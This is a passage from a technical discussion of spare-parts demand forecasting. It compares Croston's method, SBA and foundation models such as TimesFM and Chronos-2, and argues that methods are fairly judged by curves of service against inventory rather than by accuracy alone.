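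Syntetos also ran the simulation with a shortage cost instead of a service target. With a three-month lead time and α = 0.2, SBA held 8.2% less stock than Croston's method and met 1.75% less demand. Syntetos judged SBA cheaper overall, treating the fall in service as an equal percentage rise in backorders. That understates the rise, because if service starts at 95%, a 1.75% fall takes it to 93.3% and increases unmet demand by a third.

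Such a result does not show that SBA's forecast is better. SBA multiplies Croston's forecast by a constant, so for a single part, a planner can get the same stock level from either method by adjusting K. For the spare part, SBA with K = 1.39 gives the same 7.3 units as Croston's method with K = 1.28. Across many parts, the two methods can distribute a given amount of stock differently, because SBA's reduction is proportional to each part's mean and the safety margin is proportional to its standard deviation. But much of the difference in service comes from holding less stock. The same is probably true in the 38-method benchmark, where inventory was 4% lower with SBA than with Croston's method and the share of orders filled was 1.1 percentage points lower.

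### When accuracy matters for cost

Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, tested the link between accuracy and cost on the M5 data with several versions of the order-up-to policy. They found that accuracy matters more when holding stock costs about as much as losing sales, or more. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method may not be the best one for the firm, especially for intermittent items with short lead times and review periods.

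This fits the newsvendor rule, since a forecast that is too high then errs in the cheaper direction.

*Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (2026) reports a similar reversal in simulated demand for spare parts at four dealers. Croston's method had the lowest total inventory cost of seven methods, although XGBoost was much more accurate. All the parts had the same price and lead time. Total cost produces a single ranking, but only for the costs the researchers assumed.

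Probabilistic scores have this problem too. In *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand* (2023), the forecast combination tuned for the best log score did well on that score but did not necessarily reduce inventory costs.

### Curves of service against inventory

A fairer test runs each method with many safety factors and plots service against stock. If one method's curve is higher throughout, that method gives better service for the same stock, whatever target the planner chooses. If two curves cross, the better method depends on the target.

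*Evaluating Forecast Performance in an Inventory Control System* (Gardner, 1990) presents such curves for 5,661 items in a military supply system. Many had intermittent demand, and 78% had at least one quarter with no demand. Gardner replayed nine years of daily transactions and measured service by the average delay in filling backorders. The table compares three methods at the same investment. One of them, the damped trend, is a version of exponential smoothing in which the forecast trend gradually levels off.

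| Method | Average delay with $420 million of inventory |
|---|---|
| Naive | 41 days |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 32 days |
| Damped trend | 26 days |

The damped trend was better at every investment level tested. It matched simple smoothing's 32-day delay with an investment of about $390 million, which was $30 million less. Because the comparison holds either stock or service fixed, a method can't score better just by ordering more of everything.

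Even in such a test, the most accurate method may not give the best stock performance. Acar and Gardner (2012) compared forecasting methods for a maker of lubricants and fuel additives by plotting customer service against total supply chain cost. The damped trend gave the best service at every cost level, but simple exponential smoothing had the best average accuracy.

An experiment by Chin and colleagues shows why comparing methods at single points of service and inventory value is misleading. They multiplied all of TimesFM's forecasts by a constant, which adds no information about demand. As the multiplier rose from 0.5 to 2, service on the per-part measure rose from 52% to 72% and the value of the inventory grew tenfold. Error was lowest at a multiplier of 0.75, where service was 58.5%, compared with 63.6% for the original forecasts. These points all lie on one method's curve of service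 against inventory value, so ranking them by service would not measure forecasting skill.

Chin and colleagues made one comparison at equal service, between two adaptations of Chronos-2, a newer foundation model. The first rescaled the model's input using only the months with demand. The second combined a demand probability with a distribution of sizes and set stock from a quantile of the resulting distribution. To meet all demand in 85% of the months with demand, the second needed about 1.6 times as much inventory as the first. For many slow-moving parts, the second version's quantile was zero, so none were stocked.

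Curves for the Croston family would need to use the same σ̂ for every method, or they would again mix the effect of the forecast with that of the estimate of spread. They would also need to measure inventory in money as well as units, because a method can result in few units overall but too many of the expensive ones.
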